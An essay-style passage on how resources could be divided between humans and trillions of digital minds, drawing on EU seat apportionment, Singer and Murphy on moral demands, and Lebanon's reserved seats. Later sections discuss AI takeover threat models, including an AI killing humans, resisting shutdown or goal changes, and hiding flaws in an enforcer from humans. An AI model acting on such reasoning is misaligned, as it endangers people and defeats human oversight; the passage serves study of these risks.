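The minimums use up the whole budget when the number of digital minds is ten trillion short of 10^23. At 10^23, the shortage is only 10^10 units, or a ten-billionth of the budget. If the AI cut everyone's minimum by the same percentage, hardly anyone would notice. But if it used constrained equal awards, which gives everyone the same amount up to what they need, nearly the whole shortage would fall on humans, who would get 0.001 units each. The AI therefore needs a suitable rule for shortages before the first one occurs.

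The mixed rule also doesn't stop a copying race. Suppose two rival groups of equal size control all the digital minds. Each new mind brings its group another share of the remainder, but its guaranteed minimum makes the remainder smaller. The groups stop copying at about 5 × 10^22 minds, as they would under equal shares, but each human then has 1.001 units instead of 0.002. With more rivals, each group bears less of the loss it causes, so the race goes further. With k equal groups, it ends when the remainder has fallen to about 1/k of the budget, so a hundred groups would leave about 1%.

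### Seats in the European Parliament

The European Parliament already combines minimums with shares that depend on population. Each member state gets at least 6 seats and at most 96, and the allocation must be degressively proportional. *Decision (EU) 2023/2061* (European Council, 2023) defines this to mean that, before rounding to whole seats, a state with more people gets more seats, but each of its members represents more people than a member from a smaller state does. It sets the total at 720 seats for 2024 to 2029, so the minimums for the 27 states account for 162 seats, or 22.5%.

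In the European Parliament, Malta has 6 seats for about half a million people and Germany has 96 for about 84 million. Müller (2024) notes in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* that a Maltese vote can therefore have almost ten times the impact of a German one. He thinks the best justification for this imbalance is that members link European politics to national debates, which requires room for each country's main parties. With a single seat, Malta couldn't send members from both its governing party and its opposition.

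The proposal closest to the mixed rule is the Cambridge Compromise, which a group consisting mostly of mathematicians recommended to Parliament. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, gives the formula for a state with population p as

min(5 + p/d, 96),

rounded up to a whole number. The divisor d is whatever number makes the seats add up to the required total, which was 819,000 with the 27 member states of 2011. Spain, with about 46 million people, would have had 5 base seats and 57 others. Parliament shelved the idea. According to *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018), it would typically have cost middle-sized states seats, which was a major political obstacle. The European Council has asked Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026.

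Parliament also faces a small version of the dilution problem whenever a state joins. Müller lists three ways to make room: add seats, lower the minimum, or keep the minimum and take seats from every state above it. He advises against the first two, and the third increases inequality. If the Union expanded to 40 states under the Cambridge Compromise, the ratio between the largest and smallest states' populations per seat would rise from 9.7 to 18.1.

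An AI would have the same choices, but lowering the minimum would be much more dangerous. Grimmett describes a scheme that caps the seats used for minimums at, say, a quarter of the total, so the minimum falls from 6 to 5 once there are 32 states. A small state can manage with five seats. Suppose an AI also spent at most a quarter of its budget on minimums and cut them all by the same proportion. With 5 × 10^22 digital minds, each minimum would be half of what the agent needs. After the AI shared out the other three quarters per head, digital minds would have twice what they need, while humans would have only about half, which is too little food to live on.

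### Shares that grow more slowly than numbers

Müller would allocate national seats in proportion to the square root of a state's population, with a minimum of six per state. If an AI divided resources between humans and 10^22 digital minds by the square root of each group's size, humans would get a millionth of the budget, or 10,000 units each. Doubling the number of digital minds would cut the human share by about 29%, compared with half under equal shares per head.

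The weakness of such a rule is that it rewards groups for splitting. If the digital minds registered as a million equal groups, each human would have 10 units. If every mind registered as a separate group, each human would have a ten-millionth of a unit, far less than under equal shares. Humans could respond by registering as individuals too, but this would turn the rule back into equal shares per head. Groups of digital minds might be able to split within hours, far more easily than countries could divide themselves to gain seats.

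*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies a similar problem in Bitcoin, where miners earn rewards by contributing computing power and can open as many accounts as they like. If each account's weight is the square root of its computing power, a miner who splits that power equally among 100 accounts gets ten times the weight. If the weight is the square of computing power, miners gain by merging. Chen and colleagues prove that, for miners who care only about their average reward, making rewards proportional to computing power is the only rule that pays out everything, treats accounts alike, and encourages neither splitting nor merging.

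This result doesn't support equal shares per head, because a miner can't gain computing power by opening more accounts, but the owner of a digital mind can increase the head count by copying it. Allocating resources in proportion to computing power instead would favour whoever already had the most hardware, as would counting subjective time.

It could also count only agents that meet some standard. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) considers a prize shared equally among all identities that qualify. If c other identities qualify, someone who splits into j identities raises their share of the prize from 1/(c + 1) to j/(c + j), but only if they have done enough work for all j to qualify. A minimum amount of computation per agent would limit splitting in the same way, though it might exclude insects and other simple agents.

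Müller would address the unfairness of unequal votes differently. He would keep the extra seats for small states but add seats elected across the whole Union, so that each European party's total matched its share of all votes. In his example, party A wins 35% of the vote and party B 33%, yet the national seats give B 60 members and A only 56. Twenty Union-wide seats bring A to 65 and B to 61. Such an arrangement could guarantee humans some representatives without giving their votes extra weight in the overall result. That might make it easier for digital minds to accept than a human veto, but it would also leave humans with very little control.

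### How much anyone has to give up

A rule can be fair to newcomers and still demand a lot of existing agents. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also offered a weaker principle, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer thinks it makes no difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

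The weaker principle is enough to support a guaranteed minimum for humans. With 10^22 digital minds under equal shares, keeping every human alive would take about a ten-billionth of what each mind has. But the principle also applies to rich humans. If humans had a reserved tenth and there were 10^23 digital minds, each human would have a billion units and each mind would have a tenth less than it needed. A human could give away 99.9999% of their units and still have a thousand times what they need.

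The stronger principle may require even more. Singer considers the possibility that we should give until giving more would hurt us as much as it helped others. Since one unit could sustain either one human or a thousand digital minds, a human might have to give up their last unit. Shulman and Bostrom derive a similar result from simple utilitarianism, under which humans should transfer everything to the minds that benefit most and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They note that many other theories treat giving away one's own property as praiseworthy but optional, and often forbid taking other people's. These theories would protect humans' existing holdings, but they give less guidance on who should own unclaimed resources.

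A natural objection to Singer is that nobody should have to do more than their part. When he was writing, £5 from everyone in circumstances like his would have been enough to aid the refugees from East Bengal, so on this view he owed only £5. Singer replies that this would be true only if the others gave too, and most wouldn't.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) defends the fair-share view, which holds that helping others is a collective project and that each person owes at most what they would owe if everyone did their part. He thinks it is unfair to ask people who do their part to do more because others don't, though he doesn't object to high demands as such.

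This limit could be disastrous for a small group that depends on a very large one. Suppose digital minds contribute voluntarily, and a trillionth of a unit from each would keep all humans alive. If 99% of the minds refused, then under Murphy's limit the rest could stop after providing a hundredth of the necessary aid. Yet about one mind in nine billion could support all of humanity from its surplus alone.

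Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, gives a smaller example in which Jane and John find two children drowning, and each could easily save one. John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane needn't save the second child, which Horton finds highly counterintuitive. Horton agrees that it is unfair to expect more of Jane, but thinks the strength of this objection depends on how much more she would have to do. A small extra burden can't outweigh a life, though a large enough one might. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (2023) likewise argues that we must do the share of those who refuse, but that they wrong us as well as the people they failed to help. This suggests an AI should later make those who refused compensate for the extra burden if it can.

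An AI that controls the whole budget can collect from everyone, so the dispute matters more when the AI makes creators pay for the minds they create. Suppose a firm creates a trillion minds and then goes bankrupt. If everyone had done their part, the firm would have supported these minds and nobody else would have paid anything. Under Murphy's limit, then, bystanders seem to owe nothing, and the minds get no support. On Horton's view, others should help while the cost to each is small, but they need not give up everything they have.

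I think Horton is closer to the truth, but his view doesn't set an exact limit on the obligation. *The limits of nonideal duties* defends Murphy partly on the grounds that fair shares explain the limits of our duties, and that his critics tend to leave those limits out. An AI would need a definite limit, such as a tenth of each agent's surplus.

*Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* proposes judging a moral theory by what it would demand in other possible worlds as well as in the actual one. This is useful for comparing rules when nobody knows how many digital minds there will be. A minimum for humans and a reserved tenth never take more than a fixed fraction of the budget. The minimums in the mixed rule take only a ten-millionth of the budget if there are 10^16 digital minds, but all of it if there are 10^23. The mixed rule therefore looks undemanding in many worlds and extremely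 demanding in a few, and a copying race would tend to bring those few about.

### Whether anyone must create new agents

These demands would all be smaller if fewer minds existed, so it matters whether anyone has a duty to create more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on many views in which good new lives are valuable, failing to create enormous numbers of happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. On such a view, humans who refused to make room for digital minds would be acting wrongly even before any such minds existed.

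The opposite view is that we have reason not to create such minds, because once they exist they may have the strongest claim to everything. Shulman and Bostrom attribute an argument like this to Nicholas Agar, who was concerned with enhanced "posthumans". It fits Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. But if we owe nothing to those who don't exist yet, we also have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, which few people accept. A weaker view that gives existing people some extra weight seems more reasonable, and would justify setting aside at least some resources for them.

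Most of the division rules don't require anyone to create agents. An exception is a rule based on a total that rises whenever a new agent has some power, such as a plain sum of bits. The mixed rule, by contrast, can guarantee the minimum only if people don't create too many minds. This restriction, like licences to reproduce, falls mainly on digital minds and their owners.

### Goals that don't grow without limit

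Another approach is to build AIs with no scope-sensitive goals, either as ends or as means to other ends. A goal is scope-sensitive if an agent can always achieve more of it on a larger scale, as with maximising profit. Finding a cure for a particular cancer is not scope-sensitive, because the task ends once a cure is found. AIs without scope-sensitive goals wouldn't want ever more resources, so they would have less reason to seize power or copy themselves indefinitely, and no single set of values would need to control the whole future.

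Universal empowerment is itself scope-sensitive, because the AI can always empower another agent or add another bit of empowerment. A restrained version might bring each existing agent up to a sufficiency threshold and then stop. This would limit each agent's claim but not the number of agents, so total demand could still grow.

Restraint also doesn't help much unless nearly everyone adopts it. If digital minds were doubling every year and nine tenths of them stopped copying at the start, the rest would take only about three years longer to reach 10^23. Someone would therefore have to prevent unrestrained AIs from being built, and it's unclear whether an AI could do that without an open-ended goal of its own. People could also evade the rule by asking one AI to write a plan for maximising profit and another to carry it out, since each would have a limited task.

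### The rules compared

The last three columns show how many units each human would have with the given number of digital minds. A human needs one unit. The second row assumes that 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds began with equal shares. The sufficiency threshold is survival, and the AI maximises the number of agents who reach it.

| Rule | Tolerates mistakes? | Incentive to create agents | Acceptable to later agents? | Demand on others | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10^23 |
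|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | Poorly; false agents dilute everyone | Strong | Probably | No ceiling | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Equal starting shares, creators pay | Well; makers of false agents bear the loss | Weak | Doubtful if new minds get little | Falls on creators | 5 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Inequality-averse total (ξ = 2) | Poorly; simple agents may come first | Weaker, but rewards costly needs | Probably | No firm ceiling | 1 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |
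| Minimum for humans only | Well, if generous about who is human | Strong among digital minds | Fairly likely; takes very little | A ten-billionth of the budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency threshold | Poorly near the threshold | Strong if newcomers start below it | Probably | Up to everything above the threshold | At least 1 | At least 1 | 0 |
| Reserved tenth for humans | Poorly; misclassified humans lose almost everything | Strong among digital minds | Doubtful once newcomers go short | A tenth of the budget | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
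| Minimum for all, remainder per head | Fairly well, if it judges needs correctly | Strong | Probably | Up to the whole budget | 10,001 | 1.009 | From 0.001 to just under 1, depending on the shortage rule |
| Minimum for all, remainder by need | Fairly well, if it judges needs correctly | Strong, and rewards costly needs | Probably | Up to the whole budget | 10 million | 10 | Just under 1, if all take the same percentage cut |

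## Whether the many would keep a guarantee to the few

The comparison above assumes that somebody keeps enforcing each rule. Humans could do much of this at first, while they own most of the property and run the courts and the police. They could hardly do so once 10^22 digital minds share the world with 10^10 humans. A guarantee would then last only if the digital minds cared enough to keep it, gained something by keeping it, or faced an enforcer they couldn't overrule.

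### How little concern would be enough

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Killing humans would also stop them from building a rival AI. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around.

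The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that very little concern for humans would be enough to save them. He guesses that killing them would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity now produces is about $100 a year, and societies willingly spend far more than that on things most people barely care about. The guaranteed minimum for humans in the invented example takes a ten-billionth of the budget, which is within Christiano's range.

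If only one digital mind in a million cared about humans, those minds could support all humans with 0.01% of their resources. Guarding against a human-built rival also seems to require few resources. One commenter points out that running several superintelligent police officers for each human would take little energy compared with keeping that human alive.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he doubts that this would help the humans who already exist. People preserving nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the landscape to their taste, and would end up with a replica of nature. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might replace them with a version it preferred. If it cared about human empowerment, for example, it might keep people whose wants it had simplified, because they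 would be easier to empower.

This is a good objection to relying on affection, but it is less convincing against a different motive that another commenter suggests, respect for the boundaries of beings who already exist. An AI with this motive would not want to create humans or improve them, but it would leave them alone, as it would any other species it found. Such respect also fits a guarantee for every agent better than fondness for humans does. Nobody knows whether future minds would have either motive, so the argument that a guarantee would take few resources shows mainly that a weak motive could be enough if it were the right kind.

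Those who accept the argument still don't find it very reassuring. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He later suggested about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. These rough guesses concern a seizure of power rather than minds that inherit a working guarantee. But Christiano's main reason for worry applies to both cases. Powerful AIs may fight one another, and each may then be unable to show consideration for anyone else.

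### Generosity under competition

Minds that spend nothing on others have more to invest in their own growth, so they might gradually replace those that help humans. How fast this happens depends on what the help costs. Suppose selfish minds double their resources in each period, and generous minds grow at the same rate except that they give away a fraction g of what they could have invested. If both start equal, then after n periods the generous minds hold

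2^(−gn)

times as much as the selfish ones.

Growing from 10^10 digital minds to 10^22 takes about 40 doublings. If every generous mind gives a ten-billionth of its investment, it falls behind its selfish rivals by about three parts in a billion over that time. If only one mind in a million is generous, each has to give 0.01% and falls behind by 0.3%. Selection of this kind is therefore too weak to threaten a minimum for humans. But if generous minds reserved a tenth of their investment for 40 periods, they would end with a sixteenth of what their selfish rivals had.

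A group that limited its copying to avoid creating minds it couldn't support could also fall behind. If it skipped one doubling in ten, it would fall behind as fast as a group that gave away a tenth.

Time may also matter more than resources. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. A month's delay matters very little to a society as a whole, but it could be decisive between rivals. If their resources double every year, a rival that waits a month will have about 6% less than one that doesn't. If they double every week, it will have about 95% less. Christiano thinks a conflict like this is the most likely reason for humans to die after an AI takeover.

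A rule that delayed every rival equally would remove the disadvantage. Without such a rule, even a long peace might not be very reassuring. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals may prefer to race for overwhelming military dominance rather than attack early and suffer heavy losses. Once one of them achieves dominance, it can coerce others with few losses. Humans who had lived safely among growing populations of digital minds might have done so only because nobody was yet strong enough to take what they had.

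### When institutions no longer need people

A guarantee could also fail without a war or a hostile AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on them. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary to them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

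In the economy, the process begins with wages. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI systems do the work, most people lose their main income, so firms have less reason to produce what people want. AI systems may also outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities could become unaffordable even while the economy grew quickly.

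States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has pushed governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who might refuse an order. A state that taxed AI profits and automated its police and army would have much less to fear from unhappy citizens. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent because they can depend less on their citizens and use the money to keep elites and the military loyal.

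Redistribution, the obvious remedy, makes people depend on the state just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, meaning that the economy now remains trustworthy only if the state is trustworthy. Guaranteed minimums are exposed to this problem because officials who need nothing from the recipients have little reason to keep payments in line with prices.

One reply is that institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it is a much easier case than a state that needs neither. Societies also support young children and severely disabled people, who produce little, but they have relatives who work and vote. Humans might still have such relatives if some people uploaded themselves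 and stayed close to their biological families.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI without working out in enough detail how the political and economic systems they discuss would behave. This could matter because advanced AI relies on power grids, supply chains and political order. If these broke down as institutions declined, progress in AI might stop before humans became unnecessary. That would interrupt disempowerment, though few people would choose a collapse as protection against it.

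A more direct reply is to build the guarantee into the AI that divides resources. If that AI aims to empower every agent, its support for humans doesn't depend on their being useful. Kulveit and colleagues warn that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each system can follow its instructions while society drifts away from what people want. This is a serious problem if many AIs serve competing firms and states. It is less serious if a single AI controls the whole budget, but humans then depend entirely on that AI's goals staying the same.

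### Legal rights for AIs as a reason to keep the peace

If humans can't rely on concern or their existing institutions, they might rely on trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Under current law, an AI's owner may switch it off or change its goals at will, so an AI with different goals has reason to resist, and humans have reason to strike first.

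Their model illustrates this with invented numbers. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, they have 6,000 between them. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack and end up with 2,000 in total. Contracts change this by making peace more valuable over time. If each side earns 3 from every exchange, after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

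The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth at least 0.06% less than the one before, their total value can never exceed 5,000, however many there are. With one exchange a day, a side that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would still gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

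Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today, and Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but in neither case did one side outnumber the other by anything like a trillion to one.

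A large gap in power weakens the argument, because an AI that is sure to win has less to fear from a fight and may also gain less from trade. If each exchange with humans were worth 0.003 to it instead of 3, it would need about 1.7 million exchanges to match the gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that their model doesn't cover AIs that could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it.

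They think humans could remain useful for a long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may hire an accountant for $300 even if she could do her own taxes in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, even an AI that was better than humans at everything might pay them to maintain its servers if it was short of computer chips, so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work.

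But this fails if the AI lacks something humans also consume. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself and leave humans without power. In the invented example, one human needs the same resources as a thousand digital minds, so employing the human makes sense only if the thousand minds couldn't do more with them. Chips may be scarce for a while, but manufacturers can use energy and materials to make more. Energy therefore seems more likely to be the lasting constraint, which would hurt human wages.

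Salib and Goldstein also doubt that basic protections, such as a right not to be switched off, would prevent conflict on their own. Humans would lose roughly as much from granting these rights as AIs would gain, so AIs couldn't trust humans to keep honouring them. A guaranteed minimum for humans has the same weakness with the roles reversed, since humans who produce nothing of value to digital minds would be receiving a transfer.

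Salib and Goldstein also don't want AIs to have every right that humans have. They oppose giving AIs rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep comprehensive privacy, because large numbers of coordinated copies could destroy the incentives for peace. Their proposal is therefore best suited to a period when neither side is dominant and humans can still limit copying. It could leave behind courts and habits of respecting property that later minds find useful among themselves, but those minds might not continue to extend them to humans.

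### Lebanon's reserved seats

Lebanon, for example, fixed its religious groups' shares of power, and the groups then changed in size. A census in 1932 counted slightly more Christians than Muslims. In 1943, the year of independence, political leaders agreed to give Christians six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a category that included the Druze. The parliament elected that year had 30 Christian members and 25 Muslim ones, and the one elected in 1972 had 54 and 45, the same ratio.

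Lebanon hasn't held an official census since 1932, largely because new figures would reopen the dispute over how to share power. By the 1970s, Muslims were widely believed to be the majority. A civil war began in 1975, lasted about fifteen years, and killed perhaps 150,000 people. In October 1989, surviving members of the 1972 parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims and to move much of the Christian president's power to the cabinet. Each group has had 64 seats since 1992. If Christians are now about a third of the population, as many estimates suggest, they have twice as many seats per person as Muslims.

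The six-to-five rule was only one cause of the war. Armed Palestinian groups and the involvement of Syria and Israel also contributed. The rule lasted 46 years, and when it ended, Christians' share of seats fell only from about 55% to 50%. But Christians were still a large part of the population and had militias and foreign allies, so they had much more to bargain with than humans would if they were outnumbered a trillion to one.

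An AI may learn more from the missing census. A group that benefits from old numbers has a reason to prevent a new count, and pressure for change can then build up with no agreed way to relieve it. A reserved share would probably be safer if both sides agreed at the start on a timetable for revising it, while each still had some power to negotiate.

### What the strong would gain by breaking a guarantee

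Digital minds have less reason to break a guarantee if they would gain little by breaking it. The table shows what each of 10^22 minds would gain, relative to what it already has, if they took back what humans were guaranteed. The last column is for the case where 1% of the minds take everything for themselves. The veto in the last row lets humans block a project that would increase the total budget by 1%.

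| Guarantee to humans | Units at stake | Gain to each mind if all share | Gain to each if 1% of minds take it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to live on | 10^10 | One ten-billionth | One hundred-millionth |
| A hundred-thousandth of the total | 10^15 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| A tenth of the total | 10^19 | 11% | 1,100% |
| A veto over the project | 10^18 | 1% | 100% |

The minds would have very little reason to break a guaranteed absolute minimum. Even if there were 10^23 of them, all on the edge of survival, removing it would increase each one's resources by only one ten-billionth. A reserved tenth of all resources would be far more tempting to take, especially for a small faction, and even more so when other minds have too little.

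A say in decisions can fall anywhere between these. Ordinary votes for humans would be safe from abolition because so few votes would hardly ever change the result, but for the same reason they would give humans little protection. A broad veto would give humans real power, but each time it blocked something valuable, the minds would have more to gain by abolishing it. In the table, a single blocked project is worth 100 million times as much as the human minimum. The minds would have much less reason to abolish a veto that covered only cuts to that minimum, since they would gain almost nothing by doing so unless they also wanted to remove the minimum.

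Minds might also fear that if they broke a guarantee, a stronger group would later do the same to them. Suppose a mind believes that breaking the human minimum would add a one-in-a-billion chance of later losing everything. Its expected loss would then be ten times its gain. If the guarantee instead reserved a tenth of all resources, and all the minds would share that tenth once they broke the guarantee, the added risk would have to exceed 10% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. For a mind in the 1% that takes the whole tenth, the added risk would have to exceed 90%.

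This works much better if the guarantee covers every agent, because any mind can then see that breaking it would put its own protection at risk. If the rule protects only humans, digital minds could break it without casting doubt on the rules that protect them. This somewhat supports the conjecture that later agents are less likely to rewrite a rule that includes them, though the argument still depends on those agents expecting to be weak one day.

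Even if the majority would gain little by taking the human minimum, an individual might still steal it. A single mind that took all of it would have a trillion times as much as before. Salib and Goldstein write that the Portuguese Inquisition targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants and seized its victims' assets. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition used the money to find more victims. Bostrom and Shulman note that cyberattacks could make such seizures more attractive, because an attacker can take over robots and computers without destroying them.

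Even a guarantee that takes very few resources therefore needs protection against small groups. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could enforce those rights for a very long time, although the same technology could enforce a tyranny. A police force that protected only humans might take far more resources than the minimum it protected, so it would be more practical to rely on one that also protected digital minds from each other.

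The guarantee would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital society could move so fast that a human would have to survive an implausible number of wars and expropriations in a single lifetime. If it ran a thousand times faster than ours, a human would have a 90% chance of keeping their property for eighty years only if the risk of losing it were no more than about one in 760,000 in each year of digital history.

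Humans would also need a reason to trust the enforcer. The two sides could build it together, but this fails if humans can't detect a flaw the other side has hidden in it. Or humans could design it and let the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if humans can't design something good enough. Both methods become harder as the gap in ability grows, so humans would have to set up the enforcer while they could still check or build it themselves.
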